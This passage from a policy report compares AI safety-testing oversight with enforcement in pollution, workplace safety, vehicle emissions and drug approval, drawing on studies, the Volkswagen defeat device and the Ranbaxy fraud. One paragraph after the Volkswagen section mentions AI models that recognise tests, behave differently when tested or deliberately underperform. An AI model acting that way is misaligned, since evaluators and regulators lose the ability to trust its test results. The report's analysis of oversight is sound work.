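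Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, though. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and a separate group of engineering colleges to check their work. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer will get the same ones repeatedly, and some may depend on that developer for access to models or for other paid work. Random assignment would not remove that dependence.

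Rechecking test results is also harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. The law sets the emissions limit, and competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. AI test scores can differ greatly between competent teams, even on the same model, because some teams are better at drawing out its abilities. A second team could expose false results and some missing work by rerunning the original test with the recorded settings. But it would have to design a better test to show that the original was too weak, and the developer could then argue that the standard had changed.

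Deciding whom to inspect is much less of a problem with a handful of developers than with the roughly 20,000 plants that Gujarat's regulator oversaw. As in the inspection trial, though, a visit changes little if the inspector's findings rarely lead to anything costly. An AI authority that acts only in extreme cases could examine every model and still leave developers free to drop a test or shorten a testing schedule.

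The largest difference between these experiments and the AI industry is in the kind of competition involved. The factories in Gujarat had rivals, but a plant that spent more on cleaning its wastewater did not risk losing a single enormous prize to one of them. The race game has a single prize, worth £2, but no enforcement. None of these studies combines a race with a credible chance of punishment, so they can't show how large a penalty would deter a developer from cutting safety testing when a competitor is about to launch.

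## Pollution, workplace safety and car emissions

Regulators have inspected and fined factories, mills and garages for decades, and researchers can use their records to see what the companies did afterwards. These companies had real profits at stake and had to guess their chances of getting caught, unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, who knew the odds.

### Telling deterrence from targeting

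Inspectors tend to visit firms they already suspect. If a state inspects its dirtiest paper mills twice a year and its cleanest ones every other year, the mills inspected more often will have more violations, which could make inspections appear to cause pollution. After correcting for this problem, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* that enforcement was associated with better compliance at American paper mills.

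One correction is to compare each firm with itself over time. If a mill violates less in the year after a fine than in other years, the explanation can't be that regulators fine mills that always violate more than others. But an inspector might also visit a normally clean mill because it is having an unusually bad month. To deal with this, Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, looked at how often the same authority inspected other mills that month. When an authority steps up inspections generally, a mill gets more visits whether or not anyone suspects it, so the extra visits show the effect of inspections.

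In Shimshack and Ward's uncorrected figures, mills that had received a formal notice or order in the past year were significantly more likely to violate, but after the corrections, that relationship was indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers also need to know about violations at firms that nobody inspected. Large American mills must report their discharges every month, so Shimshack and Ward had figures for months with and without an inspection. The mills could have lied, but employees who falsify the reports risk jail, and the reports were not significantly worse when an inspector was present. However, a mill that lied in other months and cleaned up just for the visit would also pass this check. AI developers' system cards are self-reports too, and a regulator could check whether test scores change when outsiders watch the tests.

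### How one fine affects other firms

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators carried out 2,132 inspections and recorded 423 violations, but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. That is about $2,700 per violation, which is very little for a large mill.

Even so, one additional fine reduced the probability of a violation by about 64% across all the mills in the state over the following year, and by 27% the year after. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Economists call the effect of a punishment on other firms "general deterrence". In an average month just over 2% of the mills were in violation, so a 64% reduction would bring the figure below 1%.

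Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that managers don't know how strict their regulator is and learn by watching what happens to other mills. After a nearby mill pays a fine, they raise their estimate of the expected penalty for a violation, and this estimate can rise a lot even if the regulator's policy hasn't changed.

Whether a mill was fined mattered much more than the size of the fine. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal notices and orders that cost the mill nothing had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations less than an additional fine did, and the inspection's effect faded within about a year. But the mills were already inspected about once a year, so this result doesn't show what would happen if a regulator stopped inspecting.

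The estimate rests on only 24 fines, imposed by eight authorities. A state might also fine a mill during a wider crackdown, and other mills may then be reacting to the crackdown as a whole. Fines may also follow bad spells that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward's data make this somewhat less likely, because bad spells ended within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average.

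Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies of how polluters respond to regulators. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, they too found that enforcement significantly increased compliance, and that fining one facility often deterred others nearby. Some plants that already complied cut their emissions further below the limit. One likely reason is that discharges vary from month to month, and a wider margin makes an accidental violation less likely. An AI developer might similarly allow 25 days for tests if it expected a regulator to object to anything under 20.

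The review also covers hazardous waste, where raising the maximum fine significantly reduced violations, so the threat of a larger fine can deter violations even before anyone is fined.

Large companies may need firmer enforcement than inspections alone. In Gray and Shadbegian's study, mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions than mills owned by smaller firms did. Most frontier AI developers are large, so inspections with no prospect of a penalty may have little effect on them.

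General deterrence could be strong among frontier developers, because there are few of them and their lawyers will read every enforcement decision closely. But lenient penalties can weaken it. If California's first penalty for cutting two weeks of testing were $200,000, every rival would learn roughly what doing the same would cost, including any that had feared a larger fine.

### Publicity as a sanction

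The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety rules, but in 2016 it and its state counterparts carried out only 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1% of 8 million workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

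*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty and one with a $39,000 penalty have probably committed similar violations, but only the first appears in a press release. If its neighbours then improve more than the other's neighbours, the likely cause is the publicity. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so firms had little opportunity to adjust their behaviour to it.

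After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson's 2017 draft puts the drop at 1.7 violations and compares it with an earlier estimate that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. A press release about a neighbour seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match one press release. The draft's figure was "at least 40", which Johnson called conservative. The number depends heavily on the method, but by either figure publicity costs far less than inspections for the same effect.

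OSHA only records violations at workplaces it inspects, so if a press release changes which workplaces get inspected, recorded violations could fall without any improvement in safety. Johnson therefore also looked at inspections that followed a death or other serious accident, and these became less frequent too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports smaller effects on compliance up to 50 kilometres away.

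*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that publicity led workplaces to improve only in areas with strong unions. This suggests that employers mainly feared their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions. If employers had simply concluded that OSHA was getting stricter, those in areas with weak unions should have responded too. Customers can also punish a firm. According to Duke's account, a flavourings maker lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations.

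Ohio used a milder form of publicity, requiring visible signs wherever a facility discharged wastewater. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* reports that the signs reduced violations by about a third and total discharges by about 8%.

AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so they may have the kind of bargaining power that made OSHA's press releases effective. If a regulator announced that a developer had shortened its safety tests, some staff might leave or refuse to work on the next launch. But workers have a personal reason to object to a missing guard rail, because they could fall. Skipping a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons mainly endangers strangers, who can't put pressure on the developer by resigning or cancelling a contract. Business customers might even prefer the developer that released its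 model sooner.

### Testers who compete for customers

The evidence so far is about firms that a regulator monitors directly. Many American states instead license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much, and drivers choose the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made the garages more lenient.

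The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract customers by charging less. Most stations also did repairs, which were worth far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A station could therefore gain by passing a car that should have failed, and a nearby rival made it easier for a dissatisfied driver to leave.

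Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they accounted for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that roughly one more car passed out of every hundred that would otherwise have failed.

Stations in busy areas might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked at stations that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a university or police department. These had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched stations. It had more effect on tests of older cars, because the rules for them made cheating easier. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes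 just before the test, which left some of its self-checks incomplete. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two incomplete checks, one more than newer cars were allowed.

New stations became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did. The new stations had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory price, so an easy pass was one of the few ways they could attract business.

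New York did enforce its rules. Bennett and colleagues report that officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, with at least one at every station. The state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, equal to only about 1.5% of the stations in the study, even though earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Auditing every station at least once a year evidently doesn't guarantee honest tests.

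In a study of vehicle inspection in Chile, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), Barahona, Montero and Skorin found that misreporting appeared as soon as an area had competing testers, which suggests that the first rival causes much of the harm. Giving each area to a single tester lowered approval rates and produced large, lasting reductions in emissions without making the service worse. Companies can still compete to win the contract for an area. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Barahona and colleagues conclude that a single tester is the only solution, because testers have such a strong incentive to misreport whenever they compete.

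Most of the harm from pollution falls on people other than the driver who wants an easy pass, just as most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the developer. If one evaluator wants four weeks and another will finish in ten days, a developer has an obvious reason to choose the faster one. The slower evaluator then has to decide whether it needs the full four weeks. Either evaluator can finish sooner without falsifying anything, by planning less demanding tests.

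Missing a danger in a famous model could ruin an AI evaluator's reputation, whereas a garage's false pass on one old car is hard to trace. Some evaluators are also government bodies or charities that don't depend on repeat business. But a new evaluation company with no reputation to protect would be in much the same position as New York's new garages. Assigning evaluators at random, which worked for auditors in Gujarat, would stop developers from choosing their own evaluator. Using a single tester, as Chile did, could also prevent this if the regulator rather than the developer awarded the contract.

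### How Volkswagen passed the test

Cheating can also start with the manufacturer. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Before Volkswagen could sell a diesel car in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify that it met the limit on these emissions. Certification relied on laboratory tests in which the car ran on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds.

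Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It used readings such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its emission controls in full. On the road it switched to a setting that cleaned the exhaust much less, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit. American law bans such software as a "defeat device". Volkswagen sold about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year, and about 11 million worldwide.

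The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the gap without looking for fraud. It knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but expected American ones to do better because American limits were stricter. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which put portable measuring equipment in three cars in 2013 and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers in a laboratory.

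The team published its results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults explained the difference, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. The EPA and California then refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it gave a proper explanation. Volkswagen had won approval for its cars for years by deceiving regulators, but this refusal led it to admit within months, in September 2015, that it had installed a defeat device.

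In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A further settlement for cars with larger engines brought the American total to about $20 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, and German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion. Its worldwide costs passed €30 billion.

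### Low odds or misjudged odds

The Volkswagen emissions case suggests that a huge fine doesn't deter a company that expects to get away with cheating. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion for all the affected cars in the country, but regulators did little routine testing of cars on the road when Volkswagen cheated.

Volkswagen's managers may instead have miscalculated, either by underestimating the chance of getting caught or by expecting a much smaller penalty. There was a precedent for a small penalty in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled American claims that they had used defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. The cleaner engines and other work they had to pay for brought the total cost to around $1 billion.

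Suppose cheating was worth $2,000 per car to Volkswagen, a hypothetical figure that covers both cheaper parts and sales it would otherwise have lost. The detection rate needed to deter it depends on the penalty its managers had in mind:

| Penalty managers expected | Cost per vehicle | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties like those of 1998 | $64 | No rate is high enough |
| Total cost like that of 1998 | About $770 | No rate is high enough |
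| Legal maximum | $37,500 | 5.3% |
| What Volkswagen actually paid in the US | About $34,000 | 5.9% |

If the managers had foreseen the real cost, cheating would have made sense only if they put the chance of detection below 5.9%, or less than 0.9% a year over the about seven years the cars were on sale. A careful manager would probably not have put it that low, since every car on the road contained the evidence and a rival, researcher or employee could have exposed it. If the managers expected a penalty like those of 1998, the chance of detection would hardly have affected their decision.

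So the case is weaker evidence about detection than it first appears, because the likely fine also looked low. The law allowed a $22 billion fine, but nobody had paid anything close to that, and managers had little reason to expect that they would. The low detection rate probably reduced the expected penalty further, which made cheating even more attractive.

Volkswagen's managers may also have judged the odds of being penalized reasonably well and been unlucky. After the scandal, the British government tested 37 popular diesel models on the road. None met the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and their emissions averaged about six times that limit. Many manufacturers had used software that reduced exhaust cleaning in some conditions, such as in cool weather, and argued that European law allowed this to protect the engine. Most of them had done so for years without paying anything. A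 manager looking at the industry in 2012 would have seen widespread gaming of the test and very few penalties.

The people involved may not have made this calculation, since they wouldn't have to pay the company's fines themselves. An engineer who couldn't meet the limit within the budget had to either tell a superior so immediately or risk being found out years later.

### Gaming a test that everyone knows

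Defeat devices are an extreme way for manufacturers to game a test, but testers can game one too. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when an American state tightened its emission limits for older cars, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. So many owners probably hadn't repaired their cars that quickly. The results also dropped off abruptly at the legal threshold, much like the pollution readings that auditors in Gujarat placed just under the limit.

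Official carbon dioxide ratings had a similar problem in Europe, where Reynaert and Sallee documented "startling increases" in gaming. In their simulations, buyers usually benefited overall, because manufacturers passed on enough of the savings in lower prices to outweigh the harm from misleading ratings. Customers therefore can't always be relied on to punish gaming. Someone who uses an AI model to write software might likewise be better off with a cheaper model that came out two weeks early, even if the developer had rushed its tests for dangerous abilities.

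Carmakers also limited pollution control through collusion rather than because of competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, in a study of collusion and noncompliance with emissions rules among carmakers, estimate a welfare loss of between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion and argue that antitrust law and environmental rules complement each other. Proposals for AI developers to coordinate to slow the race carry a similar risk. It would help if developers agreed to test for four weeks, but they could use the same meetings to agree that two weeks is enough.

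After the scandal, Europe added a test on public roads. From September 2017, new models could emit no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides during this test, and from 2020 no more than about 1.5 times. The route and traffic vary, so a manufacturer can't program a car to recognise one fixed sequence of speeds. Since 2020, national authorities have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. In the United States, the EPA told manufacturers within days of the scandal that it would add tests they couldn't predict.

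Diesels approved under the new European rules emitted far less on the road than earlier ones. The new rules offer a rough way to separate the two explanations of the scandal. If manufacturers had merely underestimated the penalty, news of Volkswagen's $20 billion bill should have been enough to change their behaviour, but in at least one case it apparently wasn't. The American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty, without admitting wrongdoing, over claims that it had put defeat devices in pickup trucks up to the 2019 model year, well after Volkswagen's settlements. This suggests that the new tests reduced emissions more than the news alone would have, though the European rules also set a new legal limit for on-road emissions, so better detection doesn't explain their whole effect.

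An AI authority could run the equivalent of a road test by opening an ordinary account and questioning the model that the public uses. If the model gives dangerous help that the developer reported it refuses, the authority has grounds to demand the full test records. The authority would need to vary its questions and keep them secret, because a developer could train a model to refuse little beyond the exact questions on a known test. A model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which is one reason the European Code tells evaluators to guard against models that deliberately underperform. An engineer had to write Volkswagen's software, and investigators could find it and ask who had ordered it. If a model learned in training to behave differently when tested, there might be no such code to find and nobody who had decided to cheat.

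## Drug development

Drug companies also face pressure to move quickly. The first to sell a new kind of medicine may earn billions of dollars before a rival arrives, and the patent on it keeps running during testing. Yet Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing to the bottom on safety remains rare in the industry. They credit strict approval rules, lawsuits, damage to reputation, and the preference of patients, doctors and insurers for medicines with proven safety.

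The paper gives no figures for how rare it is, and also describes how the maker of OxyContin learned of the painkiller's addiction risks and kept marketing it aggressively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved OxyContin in 1995. Approval rules determine whether a company may sell a drug, but do much less to control how the company sells it afterwards.

An episode from before those rules suggests that lawsuits and reputation weren't enough by themselves. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, so the government could prosecute the company only for mislabelling the product as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and the company was fined $26,100. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring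 companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the drug works and wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

### How the approval gate works

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Testing usually has three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients, and in Phase 3 it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company and the FDA normally meet after Phase 2 to discuss the design of Phase 3, including which outcome will count as success, so the company can't easily choose a favorable measure after seeing the results.

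The application includes data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the submitted data. They may also inspect the factory. If the evidence is insufficient, the FDA refuses approval and lists the deficiencies in a "complete response letter".

FDA refusals are common and slow to overcome. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half on the first attempt. Another 71 were approved after at least one more attempt, with a median delay of 435 days.

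Suppose a drug will earn $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, and its maker could save 90 days, worth about $247 million, by cutting Phase 3 short. If the FDA notices and the company loses 435 days, the cost is about $1.2 billion, so cutting the trial short pays only if the chance of refusal is below 21%. The FDA reads every application and would easily notice a missing trial, so a company that skips Phase 3 altogether will almost certainly be refused after spending years on a drug it can't sell.

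This calculation assumes that the drug works. If a company suspects that its drug would fail a fair trial, honest testing will earn it nothing, and the threat of a 435-day delay won't deter it from cheating. The approval requirement therefore works best against skipped tests. It gives a company with a bad drug a strong motive to falsify results, so the FDA still needs inspectors and penalties.

### Fines that nobody has paid

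Drug companies also have legal duties that don't delay a drug's sale. A 2007 law requires sponsors of most post-Phase 1 trials of FDA-regulated products to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of collecting the main outcome from the last patient. The law is meant to stop sponsors from hiding failures. Officials didn't settle which trials it covered until 2017. The FDA can now fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late.

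DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the clarified rules by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and at any point for 63.8%. On-time reporting had stopped improving in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the 2017 rules.

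About half of these trials had sponsors outside industry, mostly universities and hospitals, which may lack staff to do the paperwork. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time, after adjustment for other differences, but their compliance was still poor. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites a full compliance rate of 43.2% among 3,951 industry trials.

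DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors, especially companies, posted far more results as the deadline approached. Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. A daily fine should make a late sponsor hurry, but in practice there is no fine, so a company that has missed the deadline loses nothing more by waiting another year. It may prefer to wait if the results are bad.

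More results have since appeared, but many are still missing. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites a lower figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be published, says the figures differ because the FDA has to examine each trial's files closely to establish whether the law applies.

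Formal enforcement starts with a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond, the FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, and a fine can follow 30 days later. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices and eight notices of noncompliance from 2013 to April 2026. The FDA had sent only 58 of the pre-notices by the end of April 2021 and has since sent around 35 a year. At that rate, sending one for each of 3,000 trials would take more than 80 years. The penalties column in the list of cases on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page is empty.

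Even if collected, the fines would be small compared with a successful drug's sales. A full year of fines at $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million, less than a day and a half of sales in the example above.

The warnings seem to work. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained the 57 pre-notices about missing results that the FDA had sent by April 2021, and found that over 90% of the recipients had since reported their results. Those who reported after the warning took a median of about three weeks. The study had no comparison group, and some recipients might have reported anyway. But three weeks is fast for sponsors who were already breaking the law, which suggests that many had not reported because nobody was checking.

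Letters may have little effect unless they come from an authority that can punish the recipient. UAEM, a campaign group, wrote to sponsors with poor records but had no power to punish them. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the FDA's 90%, because it covers each sponsor's whole record, while the FDA's covers only the trials named in its warnings.

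UAEM had also petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them (FDA, 2024). The agency replied that it aims for voluntary compliance because legal action "can be resource intensive and time-consuming" (quoted in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills). An AI authority with a small legal team would also be tempted to rely on voluntary compliance, and the companies it regulates can afford much longer legal fights than a university can.

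### Trials promised for after approval

Since 1992 the FDA has had a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can support its application with a laboratory result or scan that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. In return it must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

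Once the drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, because success would only let it keep selling the drug, and failure might force it to stop.

Many of these trials run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of 278 applications granted accelerated approval still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had passed their planned completion date, including four that were between five and nearly twelve years late. These figures are as given in Whitehall Training's *FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Causes Concerns Over Delays in Confirmatory Trials*. In a separate study described by HCPLive, a medical news site, 54 of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 were late.

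These counts depend on the deadlines the FDA sets, which can be generous. For cancer drugs approved without a comparison group, the agency allowed more than five years for 34.2% of confirmatory trials, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Chinese regulators allowed that long for 2.9%, although most of their review reports gave no definite deadline.

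Some delays are not the company's fault, since patients may refuse to join a trial in which they could get a placebo when they can already get the drug from their doctor. But *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to regular approval, and found that low benefit or safety concerns at the start were associated with a longer wait. Companies may be slower to test drugs they have doubts about, or those drugs may need longer trials to show an effect.

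Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, and that since Congress changed the rules in December 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be "underway" before it approves the drug. To decide whether a trial qualifies, the FDA looks at the company's progress so far and its plans for finishing, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

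Companies seem to have responded quickly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that ten of 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 already had confirmatory trials underway or complete. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The FDA has also begun refusing applications when the confirmatory trial isn't far enough along.

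Eleven drugs is a small group, and some companies might have started early without the law. The problem also hadn't disappeared. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* looked at 52 confirmatory studies that the FDA required for especially promising treatments, and seven had not begun by January 2024. Half of the treatments awaiting those seven studies had been on the market for over 13 months, so the FDA had approved them around the time the law changed or earlier.

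Starting a confirmatory trial earlier should show sooner whether a drug works. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* describes FDA data on cancer drugs, which reached full approval an average of three years after accelerated approval if the trial had already started by then, and 4.9 years after if it started later. Part of that gap is the head start, because both averages are measured from accelerated approval. Patients still benefit, since they spend almost two years less taking a drug of unconfirmed value.

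The new requirement may also push companies to seek regular approval instead. If they can win it with similar evidence, they may avoid the duty to run a confirmatory trial. RAPS describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. The study raised concerns that the FDA was underusing accelerated approval and found more approvals based on trials without a comparison group.

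| Duty | When the FDA can enforce it | What a company risks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the required trials before sale | Before sale | The whole market, or a long delay | Half of first applications approved, 2000–2012 |
| Post trial results | After the deadline passes | Over $10,000 a day in law, nothing so far in practice | 40.9% on time in 2019; 29.6% missing in 2026 |
| Complete a confirmatory trial | After sale | Withdrawal of the drug, often years later | 54 of 100 late by September 2021 |
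| Start a confirmatory trial, since the 2022 law | Before sale, if the FDA requires it | Refusal of approval | 10 of 11 new drugs in 2023 |

The same agency regulates many of the same companies in every row, so differences in the companies' ethics or technical skill can't easily explain the pattern. But the duties differ in other ways. Running a trial costs far more than posting its results, which makes the poor record on posting more striking. Lawsuits also punish companies more reliably for selling a dangerous drug than for failing to post results, so the gate may not fully explain the first row. The change in 2022 is the cleanest comparison, because the duty stayed much the same and the main difference was when the FDA could enforce it.

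### When the regulator is in a hurry

Companies that need approval before they can sell a drug have a reason to press the regulator for a quick decision. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has committed to deciding most applications by a deadline. For a new drug, the deadline is currently ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, counted from the end of an initial 60-day check.

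Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered just before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds that a company would later withdraw them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

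Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The first could plausibly have been anything from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also found errors in the data and disputed the result. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected the errors and maintained that the overall pattern survived. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so the drugs approved close to the deadline were riskier to begin with and the hurry made no difference. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems, and suggested that the deadlines cut short the FDA's final deliberations. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has assigned deadlines at random.

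Pressure can also come from patients with no other treatment. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, despite concerns from some of its staff and its scientific advisers. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found cause for concern in three of the 24 approvals it reviewed. In 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease. Several children later died after treatment, which raised questions about its safety, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

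An authority that had to approve AI models would probably face stronger pressure to decide quickly than a drug regulator does. A drug patent lasts 20 years, so a month's delay uses up only a small part of it. A leading AI model may be ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so the same delay would use up much more of its useful life.

### Unannounced inspections and Ranbaxy

Many of the pills Americans take come from factories in India. The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but for a long time it gave foreign factories notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, which left them time to repair equipment or rewrite records.

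In 2014 the FDA's office in India began a trial of inspections with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious findings rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the trial in 2015. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and inspectors may have picked more suspicious plants or looked harder in those years. But the result fits the theory that firms invest in concealment when they can predict what an inspector will see. It also means that earlier clean reports were less reliable than the FDA had assumed. In 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

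The best-known Indian case involved Ranbaxy, a large maker of generic drugs. Generics are copies of medicines whose patents have expired or don't hold up in court. A generic company doesn't repeat the original trials. It mainly has to show that its version delivers the same drug to the bloodstream and stays stable in storage. In 2004 a manager asked Dinesh Thakur, who worked on Ranbaxy's research data, to check what the company had told regulators around the world. Thakur found that the company had invented results for many of its products.

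Generic drug companies also compete to file first, because the first adequate application that challenges a patent can win its maker 180 days in which the FDA approves no other generic version. A company can therefore gain an advantage by making up stability data instead of spending months collecting it. The FDA's approval requirement stopped Ranbaxy from openly skipping the tests, but for years it didn't stop the company from submitting false results.

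Thakur left in 2005 and contacted the FDA. Inspectors visited the following year, but the agency didn't block imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs until 2008. In 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first message, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the settlement under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

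The FDA had allowed Ranbaxy to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, in 2011. Press reports put its sales over the 180 days at around $600 million, more than the settlement, although the guilty plea concerned other drugs. The FDA was tougher in 2014, when it withdrew its tentative approvals for Ranbaxy's versions of two other medicines and the company lost its chance of 180 days without generic competition. That penalty removed the reward for filing first, just as an order to withhold an AI model would remove a developer's lead.

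Random checks of the original records might have caught Ranbaxy sooner, but only an insider was likely to know how many products were affected. An employee who knows that an AI developer has falsified a safety test would be just as valuable to a regulator. Thakur received roughly a tenth of the settlement, which was enough to compensate him for a ruined career. A tenth of California's maximum penalty of $1 million is $100,000, and a senior AI researcher could lose far more than that if reporting made them hard to employ.

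### The Covid-19 vaccine race

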